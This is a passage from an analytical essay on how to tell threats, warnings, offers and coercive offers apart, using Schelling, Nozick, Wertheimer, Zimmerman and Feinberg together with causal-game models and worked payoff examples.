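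The incumbent's announcement of a price war is a warning if it would get, say, 1.5 from the war and only 1 from sharing the market. An entrant that knows these payoffs stays out anyway, so the announcement changes nothing. An entrant that doesn't know them would otherwise enter and get −1, so the warning raises its payoff to 0 and the incumbent's from 1.5 to 2. Schelling described such warnings as good for both sides.

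He distinguished threats from warnings by whether the speaker would already have an incentive to act as stated, because he was interested in moves that change a game. A speaker who gives a warning informs the listener about a game that stays the same, while one who makes a threat needs a commitment that changes what the speaker will do. He knew that people ordinarily use "threat" for both.

A promise also needs a commitment, but to a response the recipient wants. In one of Schelling's puzzles, a gunman with six bullets holds up twenty men. They could overpower him if they accepted six deaths, and they can make him surrender by credibly threatening to do so. But he has little reason to surrender if they will execute him afterwards, so they also need a credible promise to spare him. Most threats need a promise of this kind. A robber who says "Your wallet or I shoot" gives his victim no reason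 to comply if he will shoot in either case.

A speaker has to carry out a promise if it works, but doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. For example, providing the promised dinner lowers the neighbour's payoff by 1 on exactly those evenings when the drummer keeps quiet.

The cases therefore differ in whether the speaker would rather not carry out the response when the time comes, and in whether the response hurts the recipient.

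| | The response hurts the recipient | The response helps the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker would rather not carry it out | threat: "If you enter, I will fight" | promise: "If you don't play tonight, I will cook you dinner" |
| The speaker will want to carry it out | warning: "If you stay, I will call the police" | plain trade: "Give me 10 and it's yours" |

The trade belongs in the last cell only if the money and the good change hands together. Suppose the price is 10 and the good is worth 6 to the shopkeeper. In a simultaneous exchange, she gains 4 by selling, so she needs no commitment. If the customer pays in advance, she already has the 10 and loses 6 by handing over the good. Her offer is then a promise, and he has to trust her to keep it.

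In simple games, Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings, which depends on the speaker, identifies the same threats as the option test, which depends on the recipient. The baseline is what the speaker would do after each of the recipient's choices if she had made no proposal. If she is rational, her baseline response to each choice is the best one for her. A proposal that lowers the value of refusing for the recipient must therefore change her response to refusal, and the new response is worse for her unless she was indifferent. A warning leaves her response unchanged, so v(refuse) equals v0(refuse). By the same reasoning, offers correspond to promises.

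On Thursdays the neighbour enjoys the drummer's company, so refusing to cook for him would leave her worse off by 1, and "no dinner if you play" is a threat by Schelling's definition as well. On other evenings she would rather not cook, so leaving him without dinner would not make her worse off.

It follows that a gunman who enjoys shooting people, and would shoot anyone who kept their wallet, is only giving a warning when he says so, which is hard to accept. By the option test he makes no threat either, if the baseline is what he would do to someone who kept their wallet without having heard the demand. To count his statement as a threat, we have to compare the victim's position with what it would be if there were no gunman.

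### Does it matter who suffers more?

The game theorists R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa held that a threat is plausible only if carrying it out would hurt the recipient more than the speaker. Schelling disagreed, because a recipient who believes the commitment compares only his own payoffs and ignores the speaker's loss. In the entry game, we could change the incumbent's payoff from a price war to −1,000, and an entrant that believed in the commitment would still stay out. Similarly, someone with a new car can threaten to ram an old one, even though he would lose more than the other driver. Schelling set aside John Nash's use of "threat" for a move that changes what both sides get if they fail to agree.

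This is right about the entrant's choice, but the incumbent should still care about the size of its loss. If one entrant in a hundred comes in by mistake, committing to a price war that costs 1,000 gives the incumbent an average payoff of about −8, compared with 1 if it accommodates everyone. A large loss also makes it harder to convince anyone the commitment is real, as Schelling recognised.

### Empty threats

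If the incumbent announces a decision rule without committing to it, the rule it actually follows is the same with or without the proposal, so a rational entrant enters and gets 1 either way. W therefore equals W0, and by the overall test the incumbent has made no threat. The result of the option test depends on which rule we use to calculate v(refuse). The announcement is a threat if we use the announced rule, which gives −1, but not if we use the rule the incumbent would actually follow, which gives 1.

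The overall test's result has some merit. The entrant loses nothing, so a measure of its welfare should show no change. A competition regulator would also have good reason to distinguish a firm that has signed contracts to flood the market from one whose chief executive boasts in interviews.

But people who speak of an "empty threat" still mean a threat, and they may blame the speaker for trying. Whether the bluff counts as a threat also depends on how gullible the listener is. Let p be the entrant's probability that the incumbent has really bound itself. The entrant then expects 1 − 2p from entering. If p is 0.6, it stays out and loses 1, so the bluff was a threat if we calculate W from the entrant's beliefs. If p is 0.4, it enters and gets 1, so the same bluff was not a threat. This dependence seems acceptable in a measure of harm but wrong in a definition of threatening, because a speaker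 can threaten without success.

An unreliable threat, unlike an empty one, can lower the entrant's welfare even when it fails to keep the entrant out. If four in ten such incumbents really have bound themselves, an entrant that knows this still enters, but it gets 0.2 on average instead of 1.

### Threats at a point in the tree

Ronen Gradwohl, Noam Livne and Alon Rosen reserve the word for empty threats in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*. Their basic definition covers two-player games in which no player gets the same payoff from two different outcomes. Start with a full set of strategies σ and a point h in the tree where player i has to move. Let π be the play that results if i switches to some other action at h and nobody faces a threat from then on. Let π′ be the play that results if i follows σ at h and, again, nobody faces a threat afterwards. Player i faces a threat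 at h if, for some alternative action,

E[uᵢ(π)] > E[uᵢ(π′)].

The definition refers to itself, so we apply it from the end of the game backwards. In the entry game, let σ be the pair of plans "stay out" and "fight". The entrant gets 0 if it follows σ and stays out. If it enters instead, the incumbent's threat-free response is to accommodate, and the entrant gets 1. So the entrant faces a threat at the start of the game. A threat-free Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no player faces a threat anywhere.

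This requirement is weaker than subgame perfection, because a plan can be suboptimal without threatening anyone. Suppose the market is so small that the entrant would get −1 if the incumbent shared it and −2 in a price war. The incumbent would get 1.5 by fighting and 1 by accommodating, but it plans to accommodate. The plan fails subgame perfection because it isn't optimal, but the entrant has nothing to gain by entering, whether the incumbent shares the market or fights. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen need the weaker requirement because cryptography relies on players who can't play optimally. In many protocols, the best move would be to break the other side's code.

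In the entry game, the entrant gains 1 by entering if the incumbent is bluffing and loses 1 if the commitment is real. But under this definition, an incumbent that has bound itself makes no threat, because it can no longer accommodate. The definition was built to find empty threats, so it leaves out the committed threats that Schelling wrote about.

Game theorists also use "non-credible threat" for plans that nobody would want to announce. Hammond and colleagues give an example with their two warehouse robots. The first moves quickly or slowly, and the second can patrol to repair breakages, which costs it 1 and may get in the first robot's way. In one Nash equilibrium, the second robot patrols whatever happens and the first moves quickly. After a slow run nothing has broken, so patrolling just lowers the second robot's payoff from 6 to 5 and the first robot's from 2 to 1. This "threat" therefore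 discourages the first robot from moving slowly, even though a slow run would have suited the second robot best.

### More subgames in a causal game

Subgame perfection can rule out an empty threat only if the threatened response falls in a subgame of its own. Hammond and colleagues show that a causal game can have more subgames than the matching game tree, so subgame perfection can rule out more of these threats in the causal game.

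In a variant of the hiring problem, the firm cares whether a worker has a degree and no longer cares about her temperament. Suppose the firm gets 2 by hiring a graduate, 1 by hiring anyone else and 0 by rejecting an applicant. It announces that it will hire only graduates. A job is still worth 5 to the worker and studying still lowers her payoff by 1 or 2, so she studies, and the firm gets 2. This is a Nash equilibrium, since the firm never meets an applicant without a degree. But if it did, it would gain 1 by hiring her.

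A subgame of a game tree has to start from a single node and can't separate nodes that the player can't tell apart, such as those for hard-working and lazy applicants without a degree. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, so subgame perfection doesn't rule out the empty threat. In the causal game, no arrow runs from temperament to the firm's utility, so we can solve the firm's decision separately. The firm hires everyone, the worker doesn't study, and she gets 5 instead of 4 or 3.

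Hammond and colleagues prove that every subgame perfect equilibrium of the causal game is also one in the tree, but the tree may have others. This matters for the welfare tests because someone who took the tree's "graduates only" equilibrium as the baseline would already have built the threat into W0. A game theorist could also remove the threat by keeping the tree and requiring the firm to choose optimally at every decision given some belief about the applicant. This works because hiring her is better whatever the firm believes about her temperament.

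Subgame perfection can also be too lenient. Suppose two firms will choose a technical standard tomorrow. Each gets 3 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 if they differ. One firm says today, "If you cut your prices, I will choose B tomorrow." Choosing B is each firm's best response if it expects the other to choose B, so subgame perfection can allow the threat. But the firm would give up 2 to punish a price cut that has already happened. *Credible equilibrium* (2022) proposes a stricter rule, under which a player whose strategy differs between two equivalent subgames must get the same payoff in both. The threat to choose B fails this rule. In games where players move one at a time and see every earlier move, such as the entry game, the rule gives the same answers as subgame perfection.

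### Anger

All of this assumes that what the incumbent says doesn't change how it feels about a price war. Schelling noted that a speaker might pretend to want revenge so badly that she would accept harm to herself, and that this works best for people who really are vengeful. In *Credible Threats*, Martin Dufwenberg, Flora Li and Alec Smith show how making a threat could make the speaker angry enough to carry it out.

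Their basic game has the same structure as the entry game. The first player can share or grab. In one version, sharing gives her $7 and the second player $13. If she grabs, the second player can accept, which gives her $17 and him $3, or punish, which leaves both with nothing. If he cares only about money, he accepts, so she grabs.

Now suppose he dislikes her gains when she has frustrated him. His frustration F is the amount by which the payoff he expected exceeds the best one he can still get, and his utility is

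his money − θ × F × her money,

where θ measures how strongly he wants to hurt her when frustrated. If he expected her to share, he expected $13 and can now get at most $3, so F is 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − 170θ to him and punishing is worth 0, so he punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If he expected her to grab, F is 0 and he accepts.

So the game has two equilibria when the second player is fairly irritable, and his message can determine which one is played. If he threatens to punish, she believes him, and he believes that she does, he comes to expect $13. That expectation would make him angry enough to punish if she grabbed. By Schelling's definition, the threat has become a warning, since he would now want to carry it out. An ordinary causal game can't represent this directly, because its utilities depend on what happens and not on what the players expected. The Effective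 Altruism Foundation's agenda adds that AI systems lack the signs of anger that evolution gave humans, so they may be less able to make their threats credible.

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith tested the idea on 294 people who played versions of the game for 20 rounds, with payoffs that changed between rounds. In half the sessions, the second player could send the first player a message. First players shared 41% of the time without messages and 58% with them. Messages raised the senders' earnings and lowered the recipients'.

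In the basic game, first players shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after any other message. When they grabbed anyway, second players punished them 43% of the time after a threat and 18% after another message. Some of this gap in punishment may exist because people who already meant to punish were more likely to say so. The punishment rate across all games was 30% with and without messages, which suggests that being able to write a message did not make people much more vengeful. But their stated plans to punish rose, and the people who grabbed despite a message were not a random sample.

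The threats seem to have worked partly because recipients overestimated the danger. In the basic game with messages, first players on average put the chance of punishment at 60%, about twice the actual rate. Even the 43% rate after threats was too low for sharing to earn more on average. At that rate, grabbing in the $7 version earns about $9.70, though a cautious player might still prefer the certain $7.

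## The slave-owner and the drowning swimmer: choosing the baseline

The welfare tests compare a proposal with a baseline, which so far has been what the proposer would have done if she had made no proposal. Cases from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion", which started most of the modern debate, show how much the tests' results depend on the choice of baseline.

A slave-owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave does. One day he says he won't beat him the next day if, and only if, the slave does a certain task now. Suppose a beating is worth −50 to the slave and the task −10, so the slave does the task.

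Without the proposal, the owner would still have beaten the slave, so refusing the task was worth −50 to the slave and doing it for nothing was worth −60. If the baseline is instead what the owner morally ought to do, there is no beating, so refusing is worth 0 and doing the task is worth −10.

| | Refuse | Comply | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the proposal | −50 | −10 | W = −10 |
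| Predicted baseline | −50 | −60 | W0 = −50 |
| Moral baseline | 0 | −10 | W0 = 0 |

On the predicted baseline, the owner raises the slave's welfare from complying by 50 and doesn't change his welfare from refusing, so the proposal is a pure offer. On the moral baseline, the owner lowers the slave's welfare from refusing by 50 and doesn't change his welfare from complying, so the proposal is a pure threat, like the gunman's. The option test and the overall test agree in both rows, so the disagreement comes entirely from the baseline. A moral W0 of 0 is also generous to the owner because, as Zimmerman (1981) points out in *Coercive Wage Offers*, he ought not to have a slave at all. Putting a higher value on freedom raises W0, and the proposal is still a threat.

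Nozick also discussed a boatman who finds a man drowning and names a price for saving him. Suppose drowning is worth −1,000 to the man and the price is 100. If the boatman would otherwise have rowed on, W0 is −1,000 and W is −100, so he makes an offer. If he ought to save the man for nothing, W0 is 0 and W is still −100, so he makes a threat.

Here even the predicted baseline is hard to pin down. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on Nozick's essay, notes that the demand is a threat where people routinely save swimmers and an offer where they routinely let them drown. Most places are probably somewhere in between. If the boatman would have saved the man for nothing with probability p, then

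W0 = −1,000(1 − p).

Under the overall test, the boatman's demand is a threat when p is above 0.9, or more generally when the price exceeds the loss the swimmer would expect from taking his chances. Under the option test, the demand is both a threat and an offer for any p strictly between 0 and 1, because it removes the chance of a free rescue and adds the certainty of a paid one. Using the moral baseline amounts to setting p to 1, whatever boatmen actually do.

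### Nozick's rule

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry points out that each of these words can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. When the two differ, Nozick used whichever course the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the morally required course, with no beating, and the swimmer would prefer the free rescue, so the owner and the boatman are both making threats.

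The rule doesn't always select the moral baseline. In another of Nozick's cases, a dealer usually sells an addict drugs for 20. Today he says he will supply them free if, and only if, the addict beats somebody up. Suppose the drugs are worth 50 to the addict and beating somebody up lowers his welfare by 40. He gets 10 by complying and 0 by refusing, compared with 30 on an ordinary day. If the dealer morally ought to supply nothing, the moral baseline is 0, and the proposal looks like an offer. But the addict prefers the ordinary day, so under Nozick's rule that is the baseline and the proposal is a threat.

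In the notation of the overall test, Nozick's rule sets W0 to the larger of the two baseline values. A proposal is then an offer only if it leaves the recipient better off than both courses, and it is a threat if it leaves the recipient worse off than at least one of them. At least as many proposals therefore count as threats under this rule as under either baseline alone.

Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, reads Nozick as saying that the slave-owner makes an offer relative to one baseline and a threat relative to the other. Stevens thinks the slave-owner makes only an offer, although a coercive one. He argues that calling the proposal a threat because it coerces the slave assumes that only threats coerce, which is the point in dispute. He adds that people welcome offers and shun threats, and that nobody can welcome and shun the same proposal.

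It is also unclear why the recipient's preference should matter only when the two baselines differ. Michael Gorr argued that it should matter in every case. But people can prefer almost anything. The shopkeeper's customer, who pays 10 for a good worth 15, would prefer to have it for nothing. If that preference set the baseline, W0 would be 15, and an ordinary sale, which leaves him with only 5, would count as a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem with workers who would like to keep their wages without working. Nozick avoids this result by letting the recipient choose between only two courses, but he then has to justify that restriction against Gorr's view.

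The predicted baseline gives a doubtful result for price rises. If the shopkeeper has always charged 10 and now asks 12, the customer's gain falls from 5 to 3, so by the overall test she has threatened him. The 2026 handout takes the opposite view of a bread shop, where a sudden rise may be unfair but surely isn't a threat. Stevens admitted that, by his own test, there is an element of threat whenever a monopolist raises a price. He thought Harry Frankfurt had a better answer for Nozick's dealer, who on Frankfurt's account has made a new and less attractive offer.

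Zimmerman answers by setting the baseline at what the customer could do for himself if the seller had made no proposal, rather than at what this seller usually does. If another shop still charges 10, the customer can refuse and keep his gain of 5 by buying there, so the price rise does not harm him. If the town has only one shop, the difficulty remains. Frankfurt held that a butcher who raises his price makes a threat only if he takes improper advantage of a customer in his power, which again makes the test depend on a moral judgment.

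### The recipient's rights

Alan Wertheimer gave the best-known moral account in his 1987 book *Coercion*. On his view, someone makes a threat if he says that he will leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be if the recipient refuses. Wertheimer thought such a threat was often best understood as a proposal to violate the recipient's rights.

Garnett's *Coercion* (2018) adapts a pair of Wertheimer's cases to show the appeal of this idea. A private pharmacist sells a patient urgently needed medicine for a reasonable $50. A publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the medicine free, demands a $50 kickback. Suppose the medicine is worth 500 to each patient, and neither pharmacist would have handed it over without the money. Each patient has 450 after paying and would have had 0 after refusing, so both pharmacists make offers on the predicted baseline. Yet only the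 second patient seems to have a claim to get the money back.

The patients' rights explain the difference. The first patient has no right to free medicine, so his baseline is 0. The second does, so his baseline is 500, and 450 falls short of it. A critic could reply that the cases also differ factually, since only one pharmacist is on the public payroll. Garnett accepts that some such difference will always exist, but thinks it is relevant only because of the rights that go with it.

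To use this baseline in a causal game, let R be the set of decision rules by which the proposer would violate none of the recipient's rights. W(β) is what the recipient gets when the proposer follows rule β and he responds rationally. Then

W0 = the smallest W(β) for any β in R.

We need the smallest value because nobody has a right to generosity. The private pharmacist may give the medicine away, sell it or keep it, and the patient does worst if the pharmacist keeps it. Her corrupt colleague's only permissible rule is to dispense it free. One could also restrict R to fair rules, which matters more in bargaining, where both sides may think they are asking only for what they are owed.

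Wertheimer added that a threat in this sense is coercive only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* illustrates this with a man who hears that someone will trample his flowers unless he kills somebody. He isn't entitled to give in to that threat, but he may be entitled to damage a car if the alternative is losing an arm.

The rights baseline leaves out some proposals that many people find coercive. One of Garnett's examples is a woman who tells a besotted partner she will leave him unless he cuts ties with his religious community. Another is a government that announces a fair penalty for drunk driving. Neither violates anybody's rights, so on Wertheimer's account neither makes a threat.

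Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, describes a gunman who demands a wallet and a policeman who tells the gunman to stop or be shot. If the policeman is acting rightly, then only the gunman makes a threat by the rights baseline. Anderson finds this hard to accept, because political theorists have long held that states use coercion and need a monopoly on the right to use it. A state may also stop a private group from enforcing good rules by force, and its reason seems to be that the group uses coercion. To give that reason, we need a word that covers the gunman, the policeman and the private group. The predicted baseline counts all three as making threats, since each makes refusal worse than it would otherwise have been.

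### Can a moral baseline explain why threats are wrong?

People often explain what is wrong with a proposal by calling it a threat. This explanation is circular if "threat" is defined as a proposal to treat someone worse than one ought to.

Zimmerman developed the objection through a long-running argument between socialists and defenders of free markets over whether an employer coerces a worker who must accept a bad job or starve. Both sides think coercion would count against the system because it takes away freedom. With a moral baseline, however, they would have to settle whether the employer wrongs the worker before they could tell whether he coerces her, and Zimmerman thought nobody would care about the coercion question by then.

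Zimmerman also thought that the moral baseline gives the wrong explanation. On Nozick's account, the slave-owner acts wrongly because he gives conditionally what he should give unconditionally. For Zimmerman, coercion is wrong because it frustrates the victim's desire to stay out of the situation, or because the coercer uses the victim's preferences as a mere tool. Nozick's explanation includes neither reason. A theory with two baselines also needs a separate explanation for cases in which the predicted course of events is enough to identify the threat without a moral premise.

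Zimmerman therefore kept the predicted baseline and conceded that the slave-owner makes an offer, but he called the offer coercive because the owner prevents the slave from reaching a better situation. Whether the baseline should be set before such an earlier wrong is a separate question. The 2026 handout also prefers a morally neutral baseline and would call some proposals "immoral offers".

Kiener lists three related complaints against moral accounts, namely that they make the concept redundant, that they are circular, and that they reverse the proper order of explanation. The charge of circularity seems the weakest. We can explain why the owner shouldn't beat the slave by the pain it causes, without mentioning threats. The threat is then wrong because the beating would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "inheritance" view and names Mitchell Berman among its defenders.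 The account would be circular only if the rights in the baseline included, or depended on, a right not to be threatened. One possible exception to the inheritance view is nuclear deterrence, since some people think a country may threaten nuclear retaliation even if carrying it out would be wrong.

The label "threat" need not be redundant once we have settled who has which rights. A thief who takes $50 from a patient's coat and a pharmacist who extracts a $50 kickback both violate the patient's rights, but only the pharmacist can say that the patient agreed to pay. Calling her proposal a threat implies that his agreement doesn't count. According to Kiener, defenders of moral accounts argue that in many cases only wrongful pressure invalidates consent. Their opponents often admit that they can't directly explain when coerced consent is invalid.

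The complaint about the order of explanation is harder to answer. With a rights baseline, we must decide whether the boatman owes the swimmer a free rescue before we can say whether he made a threat, so we can't infer that he did wrong from the fact that he made one.

Garnett responds by distinguishing two concepts of coercion. In the first sense, coercion is a kind of wrong, and for this he accepts a baseline of rights. In the second, it is something bad in a person's life, subjection to another person's will, which can happen without any violation of rights. The driver who obeys a fair law against his own wishes may be coerced only in the second sense. This division seems sensible, and it suggests that the right baseline depends on the question. We need to know a patient's rights to decide whether he should get his $50 back, but to find out how a proposal affected his welfare, we need to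 know what would have happened without it.

### Three interventions on one graph

In a causal game, each baseline is a different intervention on the proposer's policy. In the slave case, the predicted baseline fixes the owner's decision rule at "beat him whatever he does", and the moral baseline at "never beat him". Neither intervention changes the slave's decision variable, his utility function or the arrows between the variables.

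We could also remove the proposer's decision from the game, which is one of the four basic operations that Mishra and colleagues describe. The baseline is then the recipient's position if the proposer were not there, which is close to Zimmerman's idea of asking what someone could do for himself. The table shows W0 and the result of the overall test for each baseline, assuming that nobody else would rescue the swimmer or supply the patient or the addict.

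| Recipient | W | What the proposer would have done | What the proposer ought to do | No proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave | −10 | −50: offer | 0: threat | 0: threat |
| Swimmer | −100 | −1,000: offer | 0: threat | −1,000: offer |
| Corrupt pharmacist's patient | 450 | 0: offer | 500: threat | 0: offer |
| Addict | 10 | 30: threat | 0: offer | 0: offer |

A baseline that removes the proposer separates the slave from the swimmer without any moral premise, because the slave's trouble comes from his owner and the swimmer's comes from the water. Under this baseline, the gunman who enjoys shooting people also makes a threat.

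The baseline in which the proposer is absent does badly with debts, however. Stevens imagines someone who owes a million dollars and proposes to repay it only if the creditor does something for him, which Stevens thinks is plainly a threat not to pay. But with no debtor there is no repayment, so by this baseline the proposal is an offer. The predicted baseline makes it a threat only if the debtor would otherwise have paid, so the same proposal from someone who never pays his debts is an offer. In the same way, an owner could avoid making a threat by first beating his slave every day and then offering to stop.

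The graph does not identify any column of the table as the baseline. Hammond and colleagues define a decision variable as one that has no probability distribution until the agent chooses it. A chance variable such as the weather comes with its probabilities, so the model already specifies what will happen if nobody interferes. For the owner's decision, the model lists only the possible actions, so whoever builds it has to add a default.

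Assuming that the owner is rational gives us a default, but it may not be the one in Nozick's story. If each beating costs the owner 1 in effort and brings him nothing, he won't beat the slave unless he has made a commitment. The predicted W0 is then 0, and his proposal is a threat on that baseline as well. If he enjoys beating the slave, W0 is −50 and his proposal is an offer (in Schelling's terms, a promise). To represent an owner who beats people out of habit, we have to include the habit in his utility function or set his decision rule directly.

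Rationality can also fail to determine the baseline. Suppose the boatman doesn't care whether the swimmer lives and would lose nothing by a rescue. Every probability of rescue is then equally good for the boatman, so the game without the proposal has equilibria with W0 anywhere from −1,000 to 0. His demand for 100 is an offer compared with some of these equilibria and a threat compared with others.

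The framework lets modellers replace rationality with other principles of choice, so they could assume a boatman who always does his duty and solve the game to find the moral baseline, just as they do to find the predicted one. They would still have to specify his duties.

Some formal models include entitlements. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) proposes one for judging whether AI systems benefit their users. Drawing on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, it represents a person's life by a list of the things he or she is able to do and be, with a claim to a basic minimum in each area. This baseline is a threshold rather than a course of events. London and Heidari also object to measuring every part of a life on a single scale of utility. If they are right, the figures −1,000 and −100 are not a sound way to compare the swimmer's life with his money.

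### Defaults in definitions of harm

Researchers who define harm with causal models face the same choice. In *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson measure an action's harm by how much worse off it leaves someone than a default action would have. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% of patients survive with either treatment.

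If the default is no treatment, the milder drug harms nobody. The riskier one harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have lived without it. Suppose instead that the milder drug is the standard treatment and we make it the default. If patients' reactions to the two drugs are independent, four in five of those killed by the riskier drug would have survived on the milder one. The riskier drug then harms 16% of patients, although it still kills 20%.

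If the boatman's default is to row on, he does no harm by leaving the swimmer to drown, but if his default is to rescue the swimmer, he does harm worth 1,000. The same dispute arises over his demand for payment, except that here he makes no proposal.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), use a default level of utility in place of a default action. An action harms someone only if the outcome falls below that level and the action caused that outcome instead of a better one. This separates how well off the person should count as being to begin with from what difference the action made, whereas W0 combines the two. But the modeller still has to choose the level. If it is 0, the boatman who rows on harms the swimmer, but if it is −1,000, he doesn't, because drowning is no worse than the default.

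Their definition also uses a theory of causation designed for cases in which a second cause would have produced the same result if the first had not. Such cases affect threats too. Suppose another robber is waiting around the corner from the gunman, ready to make the same demand of anyone who still has a wallet. Without the gunman, the man would have lost his 10 anyway, so W and W0 are both −10 and the gunman's demand is not a threat under the overall test on the predicted baseline. It is a threat under the option test, because keeping the wallet from the gunman would have been worth −10 and is now worth −100. On the rights baseline, where nobody may rob him, W0 is 0 and the demand is a threat under both tests.

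## The millionaire and the sick child: offers that look coercive

On a moral baseline, the slave-owner and the boatman make threats because they owe the other person something. Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) describes a case that many readers call coercion even though the proposer seems to owe nothing. A child will die without expensive surgery, and her mother can't pay for it. A millionaire who had no part in the illness says he will pay if the mother sleeps with him.

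Suppose the mother values her child's death at −1,000 and sleeping with the millionaire at −200. Feinberg compared her with a mother whose healthy child is held at gunpoint by a man who makes the same demand.

| | v0(refuse) | v0(comply) | v(refuse) | v(comply) | W0 | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millionaire | −1,000 | −1,200 | −1,000 | −200 | −1,000 | −200 |
| Gunman | 0 | −200 | −1,000 | −200 | 0 | −200 |

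Once the proposals are made, the two mothers face the same choice. But the millionaire makes a pure offer and the gunman a pure threat, and the overall test also labels them this way. Using a moral baseline doesn't change the millionaire's label if, as most people think, he has no duty to pay for a stranger's surgery.

### Counting acceptable options

Feinberg accepted that the millionaire's proposal adds to the mother's options but still considered it coercive, calling it a "freedom-enhancing coercive offer". *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* (Tretyakov 2018) sets out the three marks of coercion that Feinberg looked for. The millionaire intends to force the mother to do as he wants, and she has to choose between an intolerable evil and a lesser one. The third mark, the method, is doubtful because a typical coercer creates the predicament he exploits, whereas the millionaire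 merely finds it. Feinberg called him "an opportunist, not an arranger", but decided to ignore the difference.

One way to add Feinberg's view to the formal tests is to count the acceptable options that remain. Suppose anything worse than −500 is unacceptable. Each mother then has one acceptable option after the proposal. Before it, the gunman's victim had two and the other mother had none. If a proposal is coercive whenever it leaves the recipient exactly one acceptable option, both men coerce, and the millionaire's proposal is a coercive offer. If a proposal must reduce the number of acceptable options to be coercive, only the gunman coerces.

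Counting the recipient's acceptable options works better here than measuring the pressure on her, because a wonderful job offer can create just as much pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Feinberg's account, which relies on pressure, makes very tempting offers coercive. According to Tretyakov, Feinberg avoids this only by stipulating that both of the recipient's options must be evils. Someone who can happily keep her old job has two acceptable options, so counting options correctly classifies the job offer as not coercive, without that stipulation.

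Counting acceptable options gives the wrong answer for surgeons, however. Wertheimer, in *Symposium on Coercion* (1997), describes a surgeon who proposes, for a fair fee, to amputate the leg of a patient who will otherwise die. If losing the leg and paying the fee together are worth −300 to her, his proposal raises her number of acceptable options from none to one, just as the millionaire's does for the mother. Wertheimer sees nothing wrong with the surgeon's proposal and no reason to treat her consent as invalid. The count seems to measure the recipient's desperation, which may have nothing to do with the proposer's behavior.

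We could exempt the surgeon because his terms are fair, but the account would then rest on a theory of fairness. Tretyakov thinks Feinberg's account is moving toward such a theory, though Feinberg did not want it to. Feinberg also applied the distinction between opportunists and arrangers to consent. He held that a person's consent is typically invalid if the exploiter created their vulnerability, but usually only less voluntary if the vulnerability already existed.

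### Blocking a better alternative

For Zimmerman, this distinction decides whether an offer is coercive. He imagines a factory owner who kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island beach and offers him a bad job there. The owner of the island's only other factory reaches the man first and offers him an equally bad job. Suppose starving is worth −1,000 to the man, either island job −200 and his old life on the mainland 0. Both proposals count as offers because each raises his prospects from −1,000 to −200. According to Zimmerman, both owners exploit him, but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper keeps him from the mainland.

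An offer is coercive on this account if the recipient would strongly prefer a feasible alternative to his situation and the proposer actively prevents him from having it. We compute a third value, W′, for what the recipient would get without the proposer's obstruction. The offer is coercive if W is above W0 but well below W′. The millionaire obstructs nothing, so W′ is −1,000 and his offer isn't coercive.

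It is hard to decide what counts as obstruction. Alexander objected in *Zimmerman on Coercive Wage Offers* that every offer would be coercive, because the recipient would always prefer to have all of society's wealth and the proposer helps to prevent that. A university that offers someone $10,000 a week to teach also stops them from writing cheques on its bank account, which they would much prefer to teaching. If we exclude such cases by saying that the university has a right to its money, the account of coercion becomes a moral one after all.

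In *More on Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman replied that an offer is coercive only if the proposer stops the recipient from reaching the better situation through the recipient's own efforts or with other people's help. Guarding his own property is not enough. The second factory owner doesn't coerce the castaway by locking his own safe, but he does if his men smash the boat the castaway is building from driftwood, or if he buys all the driftwood before the castaway can use it.

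This reply deals with the cheques, but it makes the label "coercive" depend on history. Zimmerman says that someone who quietly corners the market in penicillin and then charges an outrageous price coerces his customers. If an accident destroyed everyone else's stock, a seller who charges the same price only exploits his customers. The customers face the same choice at the time of sale in both cases, so the difference lies entirely in how the seller became the only one.

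### Exploitation without a threat

The millionaire's offer may be exploitative even if he neither threatens nor obstructs anyone. Wertheimer uses "exploitation" to mean taking unfair advantage of someone, and allows that the victim may consent and end up better off. He thinks that calling a proposal coercive or exploitative settles little by itself, and that we have to ask directly whether to condemn it, forbid it or refuse to enforce it.

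Wertheimer's simplest example is a tug that finds a ship in distress. Suppose the ship will otherwise lose 1,000, the normal fee for a tow is 50, and the job costs the tug 30. The tug demands 400. The ship gains 600 from the deal and the tug gains 370, so dividing the gains equally would give the tug even more. He rejects equal gains as a standard of fairness because the exploited party usually gains more than the exploiter. The deal seems unfair because the ship gets −400, when normal terms would have given it −50.

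The threat and offer tests can therefore stay as they are, with a separate test for exploitation. Let F be the recipient's welfare under fair terms. An offer is exploitative if W0 < W < F. The rights baseline doesn't detect exploitation when the proposer is free to make no deal. In the millionaire's case the baseline is −1,000, and any terms the mother would accept are better than that, however unfair.

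But if the objection is that nobody should sell sex for surgery, no amount of money would make the millionaire's terms fair. Wertheimer includes the case among agreements that people may call exploitative because they exchange something that money shouldn't buy. He also includes it among cases in which refusing may be as reasonable as accepting. We ruled out that possibility when we set the values at −1,000 and −200, and some people would reject the comparison.

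Forbidding an exploitative proposal may not help the recipient. Suppose the law forbids the millionaire's condition, and he then pays for the surgery anyway with probability r and otherwise walks away. The mother expects −1,000(1 − r), which is better than −200 only if r is above 0.8. A ban on the tug's demand is more likely to help, since the tug still makes 20 at the normal fee and would probably do the job. Wertheimer calls this kind of ban "strategic intervention", and suggests asking whether people who didn't yet know they would need help would want to be bound by such agreements.

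### When the millionaire caused the illness

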